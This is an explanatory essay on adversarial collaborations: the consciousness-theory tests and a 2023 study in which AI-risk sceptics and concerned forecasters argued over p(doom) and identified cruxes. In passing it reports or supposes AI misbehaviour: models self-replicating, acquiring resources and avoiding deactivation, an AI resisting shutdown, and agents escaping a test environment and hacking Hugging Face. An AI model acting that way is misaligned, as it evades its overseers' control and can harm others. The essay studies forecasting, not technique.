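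*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan before the results were published, and its co-authors included supporters of both global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The table gives some of the predictions and the results reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

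| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Prefrontal activity reveals both what kind of thing a person sees and which way it faces | It revealed the kind, but mostly not the direction |
| Workspace | Prefrontal activity surges when an image appears and again when it disappears | None of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of surges |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | 25 of 657 electrodes showed this |
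| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised for as long as the image lasts | They synchronised only briefly |

Both theories therefore failed a test that their supporters had called important, but the supporters could still defend them. On the agreed measure, for instance, the prefrontal cortex did not synchronise with other areas as workspace theory predicted, but on an additional measure it did. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledged that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the brain region in their theory and keeping its mathematical core.

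Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the research team declined to name a winner and that the workspace camp published its own reading of the data. Leading supporters of both theories remained co-authors of the *Nature* paper. One of them, Giulio Tononi of the integrated-information camp, has since joined Lionel Naccache of the workspace camp in a further test on monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). Neither camp seems to regard the matter as settled, but both are still putting their theories to the test.

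*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that researchers who insist on tests for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing peripheral claims. AI researchers face the same problem when they look for events before 2030 that bear on the chance of extinction by 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to say more than 10%. Both groups forecast the chance of extinction, or of a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100.

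The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their p(doom). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
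| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average sceptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like something learned in debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Three credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, a change that requires evidence 3.5 times as likely if humanity avoids catastrophe as if it doesn't. A fifth participant moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

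The concerned participants were therefore willing to update a lot, but mostly in response to the news. There was no comparison group that followed the same news without opponents to argue with, so nobody can say whether the collaboration itself made them quicker to update.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues found evidence that the two sides understood each other, contrary to what some readers had suspected after the tournament. In a closing survey, each side's summary of its opponents' best arguments closely matched what the opponents had written themselves. The sceptics remained unconvinced by the case for worrying even though they knew it.

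Different expectations for the years before 2030 didn't explain much of the disagreement either. By the study's measures, any single near-term question accounted for only about 5–10% of it.

Different expectations for the longer term explained more. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would go on needing people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

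The groups were also surprisingly close on whether AI would ever cause terrible harm, defined as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing. The table gives median probabilities, which don't have to add up to 100%.

| When the harm occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

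Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing. A sceptic who came to expect the same dangers a century sooner could raise their probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 many times over without becoming more pessimistic about AI in the long run.

Finally, the two sides disagreed about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than sceptics did. An expert can hold such a starting point for decades without publishing a number, and it will still slow their response to another person's evidence.

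### Who knew whose numbers

Outsiders don't know who took part. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the sceptics aliases beginning with A to K and the concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z, and converted quotations to American spelling to make participants harder to identify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, also lists individual forecasts under aliases.

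Participants were hidden from the public, but they met each other on video calls, which the organisers recorded. So a sceptic who jumped from 0.1% to 5% would have faced no headlines, but might have had to explain the change to an opponent two weeks later. All the sceptics had also recorded low estimates in the tournament the year before. The study shows that people can hold their positions without a public audience, but not how they would have behaved with no audience at all, or with no earlier estimate to stay consistent with.

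### Committing to an update in advance

To show how informative a typical participant's best crux was, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person whose p(doom) is 25%. This person thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their p(doom) will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their p(doom) will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average to the present one, as they must for a rational person:

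0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

By Bayes' rule, these numbers imply that the event has a 5% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if one isn't.

Once someone has stated both figures, staying at 25% is inconsistent whatever happens, so the wish to be consistent now favours updating, as in Ebersole's anagram experiments. The figures also set a standard for how far the evidence should have moved that person, which the public record of p(doom) almost always lacks. If the event happens and they go only to 15%, they have moved about half as far as they said they would. Critics can point this out even if they disagree with that person about what the event means.

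The commitment is most useful when the event doesn't happen. Few experts would think to raise their p(doom) at the start of 2031 because some hopeful development had failed to arrive, but this person has said that they should. In the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only what they would believe if each event happened, and calculated what they would believe if it didn't, so the participants never explicitly promised to update when an event failed to occur.

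Their stated figures have other weaknesses. Participants first spent about ten minutes on a question about whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When they later spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below where they had started. Their individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A commitment is of little use if fifty more minutes of thought can reverse it, so experts would need to think hard before publishing one.

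People may also fail to predict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their p(doom), yet three of them lowered it within weeks because policymakers and the public were paying attention to AI. An expert who departs from a stated figure may therefore have learned something about their own reasoning, although Kahneman would suspect a clever rationalization.

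The wording of a crux matters for the same reason. When people are asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor fault that technically qualifies. They might give very different figures in advance even if they would agree completely about any particular incident.

### The best shared crux

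The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael gave a 31.5% chance that an evaluator would reach this conclusion, and Blake gave 15%.

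| | p(doom) now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A "no" would narrow it, mainly by reassuring Yael. If the probability of a "yes" is set at a compromise 22%, the best test that 22 well-informed people could find would shrink the gap by an average of about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of its size.

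Even this small reduction depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. Yael's two possible future estimates average to 22.9%, so Yael can't expect to move towards Blake. The average gap shrinks only because the compromise probability is lower than Yael's own. If two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened can't shrink the gap between them on average. A good shared crux therefore has to be something that one side thinks is much more likely than the other side does.

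Blake wasn't typical of the sceptics in one respect. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Sceptics often said that they distrusted theory and would respond to demonstrations, and this crux would test that.

On other questions, people planned to update in opposite directions from the same event. If AI caused world economic growth of more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten participants would become more worried, eight less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was near. Stating these plans beforehand wouldn't reduce the disagreement, but it would keep each side from deciding later that the growth had proved it right.

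### Waiting for one's peers

For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's own estimate would move to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, would say that their p(doom) had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

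Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than simply to defer to their peers. That is a sensible way to learn, but it works only if those people say so when their credence changes. If alignment researchers keep repeating old numbers in public to avoid attention, everyone watching them will conclude that no such evidence has appeared. One person's entrenchment or reticence could then slow updating among people who have never stated a number themselves.

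Two of the named researchers may never send such a signal, because Nanda declines to give a p(doom) and Christiano's September 2026 warning contained no number.

### What has happened since 2023

The dangerous-capabilities question stays open until 31 December 2030, so it could resolve "yes" at any time before then but can't yet resolve "no". The AI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face seem relevant, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things, and it is unclear whether any evaluator's findings already qualify. The study's published estimates end in May 2023, so they can't show whether the participants have since changed their estimates as they said they would.

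Another of the study's questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. This seems to have happened with the Millennium Prize solution of September 2026, unless the question's detailed criteria were unusually strict. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave it a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The median concerned participant expected their p(doom) to be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic expected 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. Participants who were astonished by the result but barely changed their p(doom) would therefore be doing roughly what they had predicted, though they would look stubborn to anyone who hadn't seen those figures.
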